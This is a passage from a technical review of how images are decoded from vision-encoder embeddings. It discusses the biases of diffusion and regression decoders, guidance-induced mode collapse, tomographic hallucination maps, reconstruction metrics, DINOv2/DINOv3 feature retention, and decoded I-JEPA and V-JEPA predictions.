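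Rombach and colleagues represent an image by the embedding $z$ and a second vector $v$, which stands for everything that $z$ leaves out. To draw a sample, their method keeps $z$, picks $v$ at random from a normal distribution and converts the pair into a picture. When they applied it to successive layers of AlexNet, the realism of the pictures hardly changed. The FID (lower is better) was 23.6 for the last convolutional layer and 27.4 for the network's final output, which contains only category probabilities. The 2016 decoder's FID rose from 25.2 to 352.6 over the same range. Since pictures from category probabilities can look about as real as pictures from a much richer layer, how real the pictures look doesn't indicate how much an embedding contains.

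### Where trained decoders miss the posterior

The analysis so far assumes that the decoder samples from $p(x\mid z)$. Trained decoders deviate from this distribution, and the effect on the reading rule depends on the kind of deviation.

A decoder may fail to use part of the embedding. Its samples then vary in details that the embedding does determine, and applying the rule would wrongly count those details as lost. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) is a clear example. Neukirch and colleagues froze a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model and trained an additional network to feed it the features of an image classifier. One version kept the features on their spatial grid, and the other averaged them into the pooled vector from which the classifier computes its prediction. A sample from the true posterior would have the same pooled vector as the original image, and so the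 same prediction. Only 18 to 23 per cent of the pooled decoder's samples got the same prediction as the original, depending on the classifier.

The diffusion model could draw the right objects. When Neukirch and colleagues put the category's name in the text prompt, the classifiers recognized it in 68 to 72 per cent of the pictures. They concluded that pooled features are too coarse for this purpose. But RCDM also worked from pooled vectors, and its samples mapped back almost exactly to the right embedding when the encoder was self-supervised, so pooling alone is an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that the diffusion model had not learned to use the vector. Even with the full grid, the predictions matched in only 63 to 81 per cent of cases.

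Other decoders draw only a few of the compatible images, so the reading rule counts too much as encoded. The training data encourages this because it usually pairs each embedding with a single photograph. For the rule to make sense, $p(x)$ therefore has to mean the wider population of images that the training files came from, not just the files.

Dosovitskiy and Brox pointed out in 2016 that feeding random noise into their decoder would not produce variety, because nothing in the loss rewarded different pictures for the same features. The method of Rombach and colleagues partly avoids this problem by using an invertible network, in which different values of the random input $v$ must lead to different image codes. The input therefore always has some effect, though the differences could still be small.

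### Guidance

Classifier-free guidance changes the distribution on purpose, to make samples clearer. At each sampling step, the program exaggerates the difference between the network's noise estimates with the condition $c$ and without it (written $\varnothing$). *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+\gamma\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

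When $\gamma=1$, the unconditional terms cancel and the sampler uses the ordinary conditional estimate. Larger values usually make the samples match the condition more closely and vary less.

Guidance is usually justified as sampling from a tilted distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{\gamma}$, which favours images that express the condition most clearly. When the condition is an embedding $z$ from a deterministic encoder, $p(z\mid x)$ is either 0 or 1. Raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so in theory every positive $\gamma$ gives the same posterior.

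In practice, guidance does change the samples. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. The sampler applies the formula to noisy images, and tilting a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from tilting it afterwards. A noisy image does not belong to one condition with certainty, so the exponent has an effect.

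Their main example has two classes that occupy separate intervals on a line. Every point in the right-hand interval belongs to the right-hand class with certainty, so the tilt should make no difference. Yet as guidance increases, the samples crowd towards the end of the interval farthest from the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues also showed that if the noise estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the data.

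The same mechanism should affect the cow. In a very noisy image, a green lower half makes a cow more likely, as long as grass is more common behind cows than behind other subjects. Guidance favours noisy images that make their condition more likely, so it should push the samples towards grass even though the embedding does not encode the background. Even a modest rise in the share of samples with grass, say from 90 to 98 per cent, would raise the chance that eight samples all show grass from 43 to 85 per cent.

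Experiments with text-to-image models show shifts of this kind. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), most earlier theory assumed that the images for one condition form a single cluster, which makes the loss of variety hard to explain. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, allowed several clusters per condition. In their analysis, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster and draws samples towards one prototypical image, the one the sampler would produce if it started from zero noise.

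They tested the second effect on prompts that, without extra guidance, gave an almost even split between two options, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. For each prompt, they used the same 512 starting noises at every guidance strength. As guidance increased, more of the samples showed the option that matched the prototypical image, although the other option never disappeared. Under the reading rule, the direction or colour would come to look encoded even though the prompt had left it open.

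Chidambaram and colleagues found that samples move to the extremes of a class, while Pfrommer and colleagues found that they concentrate around a prototype as their distinguishing features grow stronger. Chidambaram and colleagues assumed an exact unconditional distribution, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues assumed that the network represents it only crudely, which they consider more realistic. Both analyses found a loss of variety. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found the same in a simple two-class example, where samples at a guidance weight of 5 were too narrowly spread and matched neither the original nor the tilted distribution.

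Some decoders meant for inspecting networks use guidance strengths like these. Neukirch and colleagues tuned guidance to make the pictures realistic, choosing a scale of 1.75 for the full grid and 8 for pooled features. Their diffusion model also receives a fixed prompt for a high-quality, professional image, and they describe the guidance as acting through this text. Part of what the pooled samples share may therefore come from the prompt. Lowering the scale for pooled features was not a real option, because the decoder could not produce natural-looking images from them without strong guidance.

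### Hallucination in tomography

Medical imaging has a precise way of separating what a measurement determines from what the reconstruction method adds. Tomography builds an image of the inside of an object from indirect measurements, often too few to determine every pixel. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, considered linear scanners, where the measurements are $y=Hx+n$, with $x$ the true image, $H$ a known matrix and $n$ noise. Every image then splits into two parts in exactly one way:

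$$x=\underbrace{H^{+}Hx}_{\text{measurement part}}+\underbrace{(I-H^{+}H)\,x}_{\text{null-space part}}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which maps the measurements to the image with the smallest norm that fits them. The null space contains every pattern that $H$ maps to zero, so adding one to an image changes the image but not the measurements.

For example, a scanner might measure only the sum of two pixels. If the true image is (3, 5), the measurement is 8. The image's measurement part is (4, 4) and its null-space part is (−1, 1). A reconstruction of (6, 2) also adds up to 8, so its measurement part is correct. But its null-space part is (2, −2), which is wrong by (3, −3), and checking against the measurement can't reveal the error.

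Bhadra and colleagues defined a hallucination map for each part of a reconstruction. The measurement-space map is the difference between the reconstruction's measurement part and the pseudoinverse solution, so computing it doesn't require the true image. The null-space map does require the true image, because it is the difference between the reconstruction's null-space part and the true one. The pseudoinverse solution has no hallucinations by definition, since it uses no prior, but it is incomplete.

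In a test on simulated brain scans with two thirds of the measurements missing, a neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adults hallucinated less than two methods that had learned nothing from data, as long as the test scans also came from adults. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken with different machines, it lost that advantage and added false structures. A learned prior therefore helps on typical inputs, but its influence is easier to see on unusual ones.

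A hallucination in this sense is filled-in content that is wrong. If the cow stood on grass and the decoder guessed grass, the grass is filled in but correct, and the null-space map would show nothing there. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) likewise requires that the content be unfaithful to the true image, and excludes ordinary blur and missing texture. It distinguishes visible artifacts from plausible details that can be identified as wrong only by comparison with the true image. A correct guess misleads someone studying an encoder as much as a wrong one does, and is harder to notice.

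### What carries over to nonlinear encoders

The encoders in this field are nonlinear, so the neat split into two parts does not apply to them. The patterns that leave an encoder's output unchanged depend on the image, whereas for a linear scanner they are the same for every image. For example, changing the colour of a wall might alter one photograph's embedding but not another's.

*Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the linear pseudoinverse carries over to nonlinear networks. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the inputs that share an output form a curved surface instead of a flat one. An additional function can still describe the position on that surface, as $v$ does for Rombach and colleagues, but many functions would work, and each gives a different inverse. Two of the four equations that define the linear pseudoinverse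 also have no standard nonlinear version. So subtracting an "encoded part" from a decoded picture to isolate the decoder's contribution requires first choosing how to divide the two.

In the two-pixel example, the mean of (3, 5) and (6, 2) is (4.5, 3.5), which still adds up to 8. With a nonlinear encoder, the average of two images that share an embedding may have a different one. The average of two cow photographs is a double exposure, and its embedding may be unlike that of any cow. A regression decoder's output can therefore have the lowest expected pixel error and still have the wrong embedding. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured this in 2016 for one of AlexNet's upper layers, on a scale where 100 per cent is the typical distance between two unrelated images. A decoder trained only on pixel error had an error of 46 per cent in pixels and 79 per cent in features. One trained with their combined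 loss had an error of 55 per cent in pixels and 48 per cent in features.

The set of compatible images does carry over. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) replaces the null space with the feasible set, which contains all realistic images that could have produced a given measurement. The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between any two of its images. If a decoder draws only realistic images that fit the measurement, no detail it invents can be larger than this diameter.

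They also proved that if a decoder's outputs always fit the measurement and lie close together, within less than half the diameter of the feasible set, then the decoder produces a false detail for some compatible image. When two very different images are both possible, a decoder that always draws something near the first must be wrong whenever the second is the true one. For example, a decoder that always puts cows on grass is wrong about every cow on a beach. Re-encoding the output would not reveal this error, because both cow images have the same embedding.

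Agreement among samples is therefore reassuring only when the feasible set is small, and the samples cannot show how large it is. Iagaru and colleagues warn that methods that treat low variation among samples as a sign of confidence can hide hallucinations. They estimate the feasible set's diameter from data by finding images whose measurements agree to within the noise and recording the greatest distance between them. A limited dataset gives an underestimate because the most different pair may be missing.

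Applying this to an encoder requires choosing how close two embeddings must be to count as equal, because two different photographs almost never have exactly the same embedding. For a scanner, the noise level would settle this. An encoder might record "cow" in large values and leave a trace of the beach in the sixth decimal place. Samples from the exact posterior would reflect that trace and always show sand, while a decoder trained on a finite set of images would probably miss it and draw grass. Bhadra and colleagues faced a similar problem with patterns that a scanner detects only faintly, and moved those below a chosen threshold into the null space. Whether such a trace counts as encoded depends on how precisely the programs that use the embedding can read it.

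## How much of an image do current self-supervised features retain?

How much of an image the features retain depends first on whether the encoder returns a pooled vector or a grid of patch features. DINOv2, the encoder in most of the studies below, is a vision transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each patch's vector using the others. Its base version describes a picture with 256 vectors of 768 numbers each. The total, 196,608, equals the number of values in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, so the grid is large enough to hold the whole picture. Each vector also corresponds to one location in the image, which helps to determine the layout.

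Averaging the grid into a pooled vector removes the link between each patch vector and its place in the image. Shuffling the patch vectors would leave their average unchanged, so the average can describe the layout only if the individual vectors already contain information about position. Some do, since RCDM's samples preserved an animal's pose and size even though it worked from pooled vectors.

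Transformers often have another single vector, the class token, which passes through the layers alongside the patches and gathers information about the whole image. In *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*, Balmaseda, Lin and Yang (2026) designed an image generator on the premise that training to match altered views makes this token keep coarse meaning and drop detail and layout, so their model takes the detail from the patch vectors. If the premise is right, pictures decoded from a class token alone should agree on the subject but differ in pose and position. The RCDM results give some reason to doubt it. In those results, the embedding below the projector kept much more than the training objective required, and Balmaseda and colleagues also take their token from below a projector.

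### FeatInv: a grid and a pooled vector in the same decoder

Neukirch and colleagues' decoder, FeatInv, allows a direct comparison. It uses the frozen diffusion model MiniSD, a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion that generates 256 by 256 pixel images. The features enter through a ControlNet, a common add-on for steering such models. The ControlNet copies blocks of the frozen network, trains the copies to process the new input, and adds their outputs to those of the original blocks. The connecting layers start with weights of zero, so training begins from the unaltered diffusion model, and the features gain influence only as far as they help remove noise.

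The features also have to fit the diffusion model's internal grid. ResNet50, for example, produces a 7 by 7 grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each. The program enlarges this grid to 32 by 32 by interpolation, and a small convolutional network reduces each vector to 320 numbers. For the pooled version, the program copies the single vector to every position in the 32 by 32 grid and reduces the copies in the same way.

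The three main encoders were ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2. All three are classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the experiment is better evidence about grids and pooled vectors than about self-supervision. Neukirch and colleagues decoded the features of ten validation photographs from each of ImageNet's thousand categories, then re-encoded the decoded pictures. They computed the cosine similarity between the original and re-encoded features at each grid position and took the median. They also checked whether the classifier's top prediction for the original was among its top five for the decoded picture.

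| Encoder | Cosine similarity, grid | Cosine similarity, pooled | Category in top five, grid | Category in top five, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 87% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 94% | 42% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 95% | 47% |

The cosine comparison puts the pooled decoder at a disadvantage, because it never received the features of individual positions. The category test is fairer, and decoding from the grid also does clearly better on it. Pictures decoded from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 grids also resembled the originals in colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 had the right composition but matched colour and texture much less closely.

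Other networks could also classify the pictures, so the decoder had drawn recognizable objects rather than patterns that only one classifier accepts. ResNet50 chose the same top category as for the original in 77 per cent of the pictures decoded from SwinV2's features, but in only 63 per cent of those decoded from its own features.

These scores still underestimate what the features contain. When Neukirch and colleagues replaced the small convolutional network that processes SwinV2's grid with an attention-based one, cosine similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and first-choice agreement from 81 to 55 per cent. Both runs used the same features and diffusion model, so the drop came entirely from the network connecting them.

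FeatInv aims to generate a natural image whose features match those of the photograph, not to reproduce the photograph itself. A bird with different plumage would count as a success if the encoder gave it the same features. Pictures whose features match better are not always more realistic. Those generated from a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe had a higher cosine similarity than those from the original ResNet50 (0.50 against 0.40), but a worse FID (18.58 against 12.32).

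The team also used FeatInv to study what individual directions in feature space represent. They reduced one component of ConvNeXt's features to a quarter of its strength, decoded the original and altered features from the same starting noise, and compared the pictures pixel by pixel. They took the median difference over five starting noises. For photographs of indigo buntings, weakening one component changed mainly the background, another the bird's head and breast, and a third the branches. Using the same noise removes one source of difference, though the decoder's prior still determines what replaces the weakened component.

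### Representation autoencoders

An autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input. Many image generators work inside the compressed space of such a model, most often SD-VAE, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, replaced its encoder with a frozen one such as DINOv2 and trained only a new decoder. They call the result a representation autoencoder, or RAE. The decoder is a transformer that turns each patch vector back into a square of pixels, using the other vectors as context. It minimizes

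$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_1+\omega_L\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{x},x)+\omega_G\lambda\,\mathrm{GAN}(\hat{x},x),$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The three terms are a pixel error, a perceptual distance explained below and an adversarial loss, the combination that Dosovitskiy and Brox used in 2016. The weights $\omega_L$, $\omega_G$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. Like theirs, this decoder gives one picture per embedding.

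Zheng and colleagues scored the decoders by reconstruction FID, which compares a set of reconstructions with the original photographs. Lower scores are better, and all three encoders beat SD-VAE's 0.62: DINOv2 scored 0.49, SigLIP2 (trained on captioned images) 0.53, and MAE (a masked autoencoder) 0.16. They took this as evidence against the common belief that encoders trained for meaning cannot support faithful reconstruction.

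FID is weak evidence for that conclusion. It fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the features that a standard network computes from each set of images, then compares the two fits:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The formula doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own photograph, so shuffling the reconstructions would not change the score. The score also depends on the size of the decoder. For the same DINOv2 features, a larger decoder improved it from 0.58 to 0.49. The number of images matters too, and *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026) warns against comparing scores computed from different numbers of images. FeatInv's FID of 7.14 for ConvNeXt, computed on 10,000 pictures, is therefore not comparable to an RAE's score on the full validation set.

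A low reconstruction FID doesn't require the full grid of patch vectors. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, trained a network to compress DINOv2's 256 patch vectors into 32 and then restore the grid, which an RAE decoder turned into a picture. With 64 numbers per compressed vector, the reconstruction FID was 0.97. The compressed code had 2,048 numbers, as many as a ResNet-50's pooled vector, but it still described the layout. Setting one of the 32 vectors to zero usually changed only one region of the picture. A code this small can therefore hold a layout if training rewards it, so size alone doesn't explain the poor results from pooled features.

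Calvo-González and Fleuret also note that the RAE decoder may distort colours in images unlike its training data. This could happen because DINOv2, which is trained to match recoloured views of an image, discards some colour information and the decoder fills it in from its prior. But the decoder could make similar errors even if the features retained the colour, because it was not trained to decode such images.

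### MAE and DINOv2 under a paired metric

LPIPS compares each reconstruction with its own original. It is a perceptual loss computed at several layers of a pretrained network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, and identical pictures score 0. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*, Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) reported both metrics for RAE decoders and an SD-VAE.

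| Encoder | Reconstruction FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, base | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.49 | 0.255 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.52 | 0.266 |

DINOv2 beats SD-VAE on FID, but its LPIPS is nearly twice as high. Its reconstructions look like ImageNet photographs but aren't especially close to the originals. The MAE and DINOv2 decoders followed the same recipe, and both were trained to reduce LPIPS, so most of the gap between MAE's 0.11 and DINOv2's 0.255 probably comes from the features. That fits how the encoders learn, since MAE has to predict pixels, while DINOv2 can discard any detail that doesn't help it match views.

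The order reverses when researchers train a model to generate new images in each feature space. Plocher and colleagues used the same generator for both and obtained an FID of 6.43 with DINOv2 features and 28.00 with MAE features, or 12.69 at MAE's best guidance setting. They computed the MAE figures from 10,000 images and the DINOv2 figure from 50,000, but the difference in sample size can't explain so wide a gap. Ghosh, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *DINO Forcing Flow Models*, found the same order with a different method. Their generator predicts an encoder's features of the image it is generating and uses the prediction as a guide. Its FID was 3.04 with DINOv2 and 7.97 with MAE.

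A generation score measures how well a second model can learn to produce plausible features and how good the decoded results look, not how much of a real photograph its features retain. Improving generation can even worsen reconstruction within the same decoder. Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the features while training their decoder so that it would tolerate a generator's imperfect output. The FID of generated images improved from 4.81 to 4.28, but reconstruction FID worsened from 0.49 to 0.57 because the noise hid fine detail. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also added noise for this purpose in *One Layer Is Enough*.

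### Pixel accuracy

The strictest metric is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared pixel error. At 20 decibels, the typical error is a tenth of the full range from black to white. Each further 6 decibels halve it. If the pixels in a collection of photographs have a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, a decoder that ignores its input and always returns the mean scores about 12 decibels. That gives a rough floor for judging the figures below.

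PSNR ignores structure, so researchers often add SSIM, the structural similarity index. SSIM compares small windows $x$ and $y$ at the same place in two pictures:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The formula uses the means $\mu$ to compare brightness, and the variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ to compare contrast and pattern. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

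Ghosh and colleagues' generator can also act as a decoder. They replaced its predicted features with the real DINOv2 features of a photograph and gave it no category label. The version that works in SD-VAE's compressed space reconstructed the photographs at 16.86 decibels with an SSIM of 0.48. The version that works directly on pixels reached 14.33 decibels and 0.44. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the features provide very good local information. The scores are modest, with typical pixel errors of about 14 and 19 per cent of the range, but both versions had received real features in only 5 per cent of their training. The 2.5-decibel gap must come from the generators, since the features were the same.

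A generative decoder is also at a disadvantage on this metric. Suppose it samples perfectly from the images compatible with an embedding $z$. The original $x$ and the sample $x'$ are then independent draws from the same distribution, whose mean is $m$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2 .$$

An ideal regression decoder would return $m$ and have half the error of a perfect sampler, so it would score $10\log_{10}2 \approx 3$ dB higher. A diffusion decoder can therefore score lower than a regression decoder while using the embedding equally well.

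A comparison in *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) needs that correction. It gave two decoders the same DINOv2 features of 50 unseen street photographs. The RAE decoder scored 20.14 decibels and the diffusion decoder 18.21, a gap of less than 3 decibels. But the RAE decoder kept text on signs and window details that the diffusion decoder lost. Knowledge of typical streets can't supply the words on a particular sign, so the features must have contained them, and the diffusion decoder had not learned to use them. A researcher who saw only the diffusion decoder's pictures would have concluded that DINOv2 discards the text.

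### The final layer and the layers below it

All the DINOv2 scores above come from the encoder's last layer. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much more the earlier layers contain. They used the 24-layer large version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. They kept the encoder frozen and gave the decoder the sum of the last $K$ layers' features, $\sum_{\ell=25-K}^{24} z_\ell$, where $z_\ell$ is the feature grid from layer $\ell$. The sum is the same size as a single layer's grid.

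Reconstructions from the last layer alone reached 18.93 decibels. Using 23 layers raised this to 27.03, which cuts the typical pixel error from about 11 to about 4 per cent of the range. The accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet, the standard test of an encoder, hardly changed (85.39 against 85.24 per cent), so it would not reveal this difference.

Later layers cannot add information about the image, so the 8-decibel gap means that they either discard detail or store it in a form this decoder cannot use. A score for DINOv3 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer. The score also depends on the decoder's training data. On the street photographs, the 23-layer features gave 26.8 decibels with a decoder trained on ImageNet and 29.1 with one trained on more general images.

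Again, more faithful features did not produce better generated images. Without guidance, Singh and colleagues got their best FID, 1.50, using roughly the last layer alone, and using 23 layers worsened it to 3.01. With guidance, seven layers worked best.

### Inversion without a learned image prior

All the decoders so far were trained on photographs, so some of the detail in their pictures may come from that training rather than from the features. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, avoided trained decoders for this reason. They searched for an image whose features match a target, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done, but used a method called deep image prior to avoid meaningless pixel patterns. In this method, an untrained convolutional network turns a fixed random input into a picture. The program adjusts the network's weights over 10,000 steps to bring the picture's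 features closer to the target. Even without training, the network's architecture produces smooth, coherent patterns more easily than pixel noise.

They also tested how precisely the features have to be known. An encoder might leave a trace of the beach only in the sixth decimal place, where even slight noise would destroy it. They added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs, inverted the noisy features, and compared each result with the original photograph. They measured distance as 1 minus the correlation between two sets of numbers, called the correlation distance. An image counted as recovered if its pixels were within 0.1 of the original's. The "representation size" of an image is the greatest distance its features can move before recovery fails.

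To produce a correlation distance $c$, the noise needs a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\approx \mathrm{Var}(h)\left(\frac{1}{(1-c)^2}-1\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the variance of the features. For a distance of 0.7, the noise must have ten times the variance of the features themselves. Images were still recoverable at that distance from the lower layers of VGG19, an older supervised classifier. The average representation size was 0.81 in its first convolutional layer and 0.73 at the start of its third block, then fell to 0.40 in the fourth and 0.11 in the fifth. In the last two blocks it also varied widely from image to image.

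This tolerance is possible because the early layers describe each image with far more numbers than it has pixels. Most random changes to the features don't correspond to any possible image, so the search for a matching picture averages them out. Onoo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model in which 100 artificial neurons encode one number. The result applies only to random noise. The adversarial images showed that a tiny change in a chosen direction can move an embedding into another category.

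The untrained network removes some noise by itself. When Onoo and colleagues left out the encoder and added noise directly to the pixels, the representation size was 0.32. This is well below the values for VGG19's early layers, so the network can't account for those values, but it is above the value for the fifth block. They also repeated the VGG19 inversions by adjusting pixels directly, without the untrained network, and report that their findings held. Images of pure noise had a representation size of zero in every layer, which they connect to what the encoder has learned. This may also be partly because the untrained network tends not to produce noise.

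DINOv2 showed a similar pattern in its lower and middle layers, where images survived heavy noise. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that earlier layers hold the detail, and it is stronger evidence because no trained decoder could have supplied that detail. The result does not show how much the last layer retains, because Onoo and colleagues sampled the transformers at quarter depths, such as layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 12. The RAE decoders for DINOv2 work from the end of the network.

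The two approaches give different results for encoders trained on captioned images. When Onoo and colleagues inverted CLIP, the best-known encoder of this kind, the results were unstable and often a single flat colour. Zheng and colleagues' trained decoder did not have this problem with SigLIP2, which learns in a similar way. The comparison is loose because the models differ. But the flat colours appeared across CLIP's layers, including early ones from which Onoo and colleagues measured good recovery for some images, so the search probably failed to find a matching picture that existed.

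## What do decoded I-JEPA and V-JEPA predictions show?

The decoders described so far start from the embedding of an image. I-JEPA and its video counterpart V-JEPA also have a predictor, which outputs features for a region missing from the input. Decoding these features produces a picture of the prediction, which can be wrong about the scene even if it matches the predictor's output perfectly.

I-JEPA and V-JEPA use mask tokens to specify which patches to predict. Each mask token is a learned vector, the same for every patch, plus a code for the patch's position. The predictor takes these tokens and the features of the visible patches, and outputs a predicted feature vector for each token. It has no random input, so the same context and positions always give the same prediction.

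The target encoder processes the complete image, so its features for a hidden patch can include information about the patch's surroundings. This helps training. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports that accuracy on a linear ImageNet test with 1 per cent of the labels fell from 67.3 to 56.1 per cent when the target encoder received only the hidden block. The surrounding information also complicates decoding, because the features predicted for a hidden patch may partly describe the visible parts of the image.

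### I-JEPA: one vector for each hidden block

The I-JEPA team decoded predictions to test whether the predictor represents uncertainty about position. They froze the encoder and predictor, averaged the predictor's outputs over a hidden block, and trained an RCDM decoder on these averages for 300,000 steps. A block in their model covers roughly 40 to 50 patches, each predicted as a vector of 1,280 numbers, and averaging reduces these to a single vector.

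They drew several samples for each block and interpreted them using RCDM's rule. The samples agreed on the object part and its pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car. From the differences between samples, they concluded that the predictor correctly captures uncertainty about position and discards fine detail and background.

The agreement on pose is good evidence that the vector encodes pose when the pose could easily have been different. A bird can face either way, so if all the samples face the correct way, the direction probably came from the vector. Cars are nearly always upright, so the decoder's prior alone could explain why the top of a car looks correct.

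The conclusion about position is less secure because averaging may have removed the position information. Even if the predictor had located the bird's back exactly, the decoder might not have had enough information to draw it in the right place. Decoding the averaged target features of the same block would help test this. The target encoder receives the block as input, so if the position still varied, uncertainty about the scene could not be the reason.

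The team also decoded the target encoder's average-pooled features for complete images. Those samples kept the objects and their poses but again lost fine detail and background, so the predictor may not be the cause of that loss. The predictor is trained to match these features, and this training does little to make it supply anything they lack. Samples from the masked Siamese network MSN, also decoded from pooled features, varied more, including in pose, scale and the number of objects. Pooling alone therefore does not determine how much of the layout survives, although the two encoders also differed in size and patch size.

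### V-JEPA: samples pasted into a video

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) introduced V-JEPA in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*. The model divides a clip of 16 frames into 1,568 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels in two consecutive frames. The training masks hide about 90 per cent of the clip on average. They cover the same area in every frame, which makes it harder to fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring frame.

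To inspect the predictions, Bardes and colleagues froze the encoder and predictor and trained a conditional diffusion decoder. The decoder received only the features predicted for the hidden region, not the visible part of the video. They then pasted the decoder's samples into the original video.

They report that the samples fit the visible surroundings in space and time, and show a variety of objects in different places with consistent motion. In some samples, an object stays the same after something partly hides it, which they describe as an understanding of object permanence. Their evidence is a set of example videos, without measurements.

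The fit between the decoded regions and their surroundings is more informative because the decoder does not receive the visible video. If it did, it might continue the surrounding colours and edges. Without it, any match has to come through the predicted features. Those features may also encode information about the surroundings, so a matching border does not prove that the model inferred what was hidden.

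The evidence for motion and object permanence is weaker. A decoder trained to draw several frames together would learn that objects usually move smoothly and do not vanish, so it could add both properties to almost any prediction. Giving it the features predicted for a different video would show how much of the coherence between frames depends on having the correct features.

### Do the predictions go beyond copying?

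Yamada and Tsai (2026), in *PhiJEPA*, tested what predictions contain without using a decoder. They trained a simplified I-JEPA and their own variant, PhiJEPA, which adds a second prediction step and learns from images with altered colours, blur and noise. For each model, they fitted a linear layer to label the objects in a photograph from the encoder's features of the complete image. They then applied it to the features predicted for hidden patches when only a quarter of the patches were visible.

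The score is the mean intersection over union. For each category, it divides the area that the layer labels correctly by the area that the layer, the human annotators or both assign to that category. It then averages the results over categories, and perfect labels score 100.

| Features used | Simplified I-JEPA | PhiJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| True features, complete image | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Predicted features | 44.3 | 49.1 |
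| Predicted features, far from visible patches | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Copy of nearest visible patch, same far patches | 32.6 | 32.9 |

"Far" means at least two patches away from anything visible. The predictions beat copying by 11 to 16 points there, even though the copied features had the advantage of coming from an encoder that had processed the complete image. The predictors therefore infer something about hidden content. Predicted features scored about 20 points lower than features computed from the image, although some of that gap may arise because the linear layer was fitted to encoder features and suits predicted ones less well.

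In one example, a train was hidden, and the linear layer labelled the simplified I-JEPA's prediction for it as a bus. A faithful decoder would draw a bus from this prediction, and the mistake would come from the predictor, not the decoder's prior. Yamada and Tsai warn that a predictor may produce plausible but incorrect content when the visible context is not enough to determine what is hidden.

They also tested the predictions in planning on Push-T, covering the T-shaped block in the robot's starting image. A planner using PhiJEPA's features succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, and filling in the covered features with the predictor raised this to 59 per cent. Copying the nearest visible features instead gave 55 per cent. Each figure has an uncertainty of up to 4 points, so this result is only weak evidence that prediction works better than copying.

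### One prediction for many possible scenes

Often several things could be in the hidden region, but the predictor can return only one set of features. A regression decoder trained on squared error does best by returning a mean. Dinh and Vo (2026) show in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that I-JEPA's best prediction is likewise the mean of the features the hidden patch could have, given the context. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) points out that this mean often lies in the empty space between valid possibilities. The prediction also has no measure of confidence. Huang (2026) explains in *VJEPA* that training on squared error amounts to assuming the same fixed spread around every prediction, however much the context narrows the possibilities.

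V-JEPA minimizes the absolute error instead, so its best prediction is the median, taken separately for each number in the vector. Suppose a hidden bird faces left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and two of its features are (1, 0) when it faces left and (0, 1) when it faces right. The mean is (0.6, 0.4), which no real bird produces, while the median is (1, 0), which is what a bird facing left produces.

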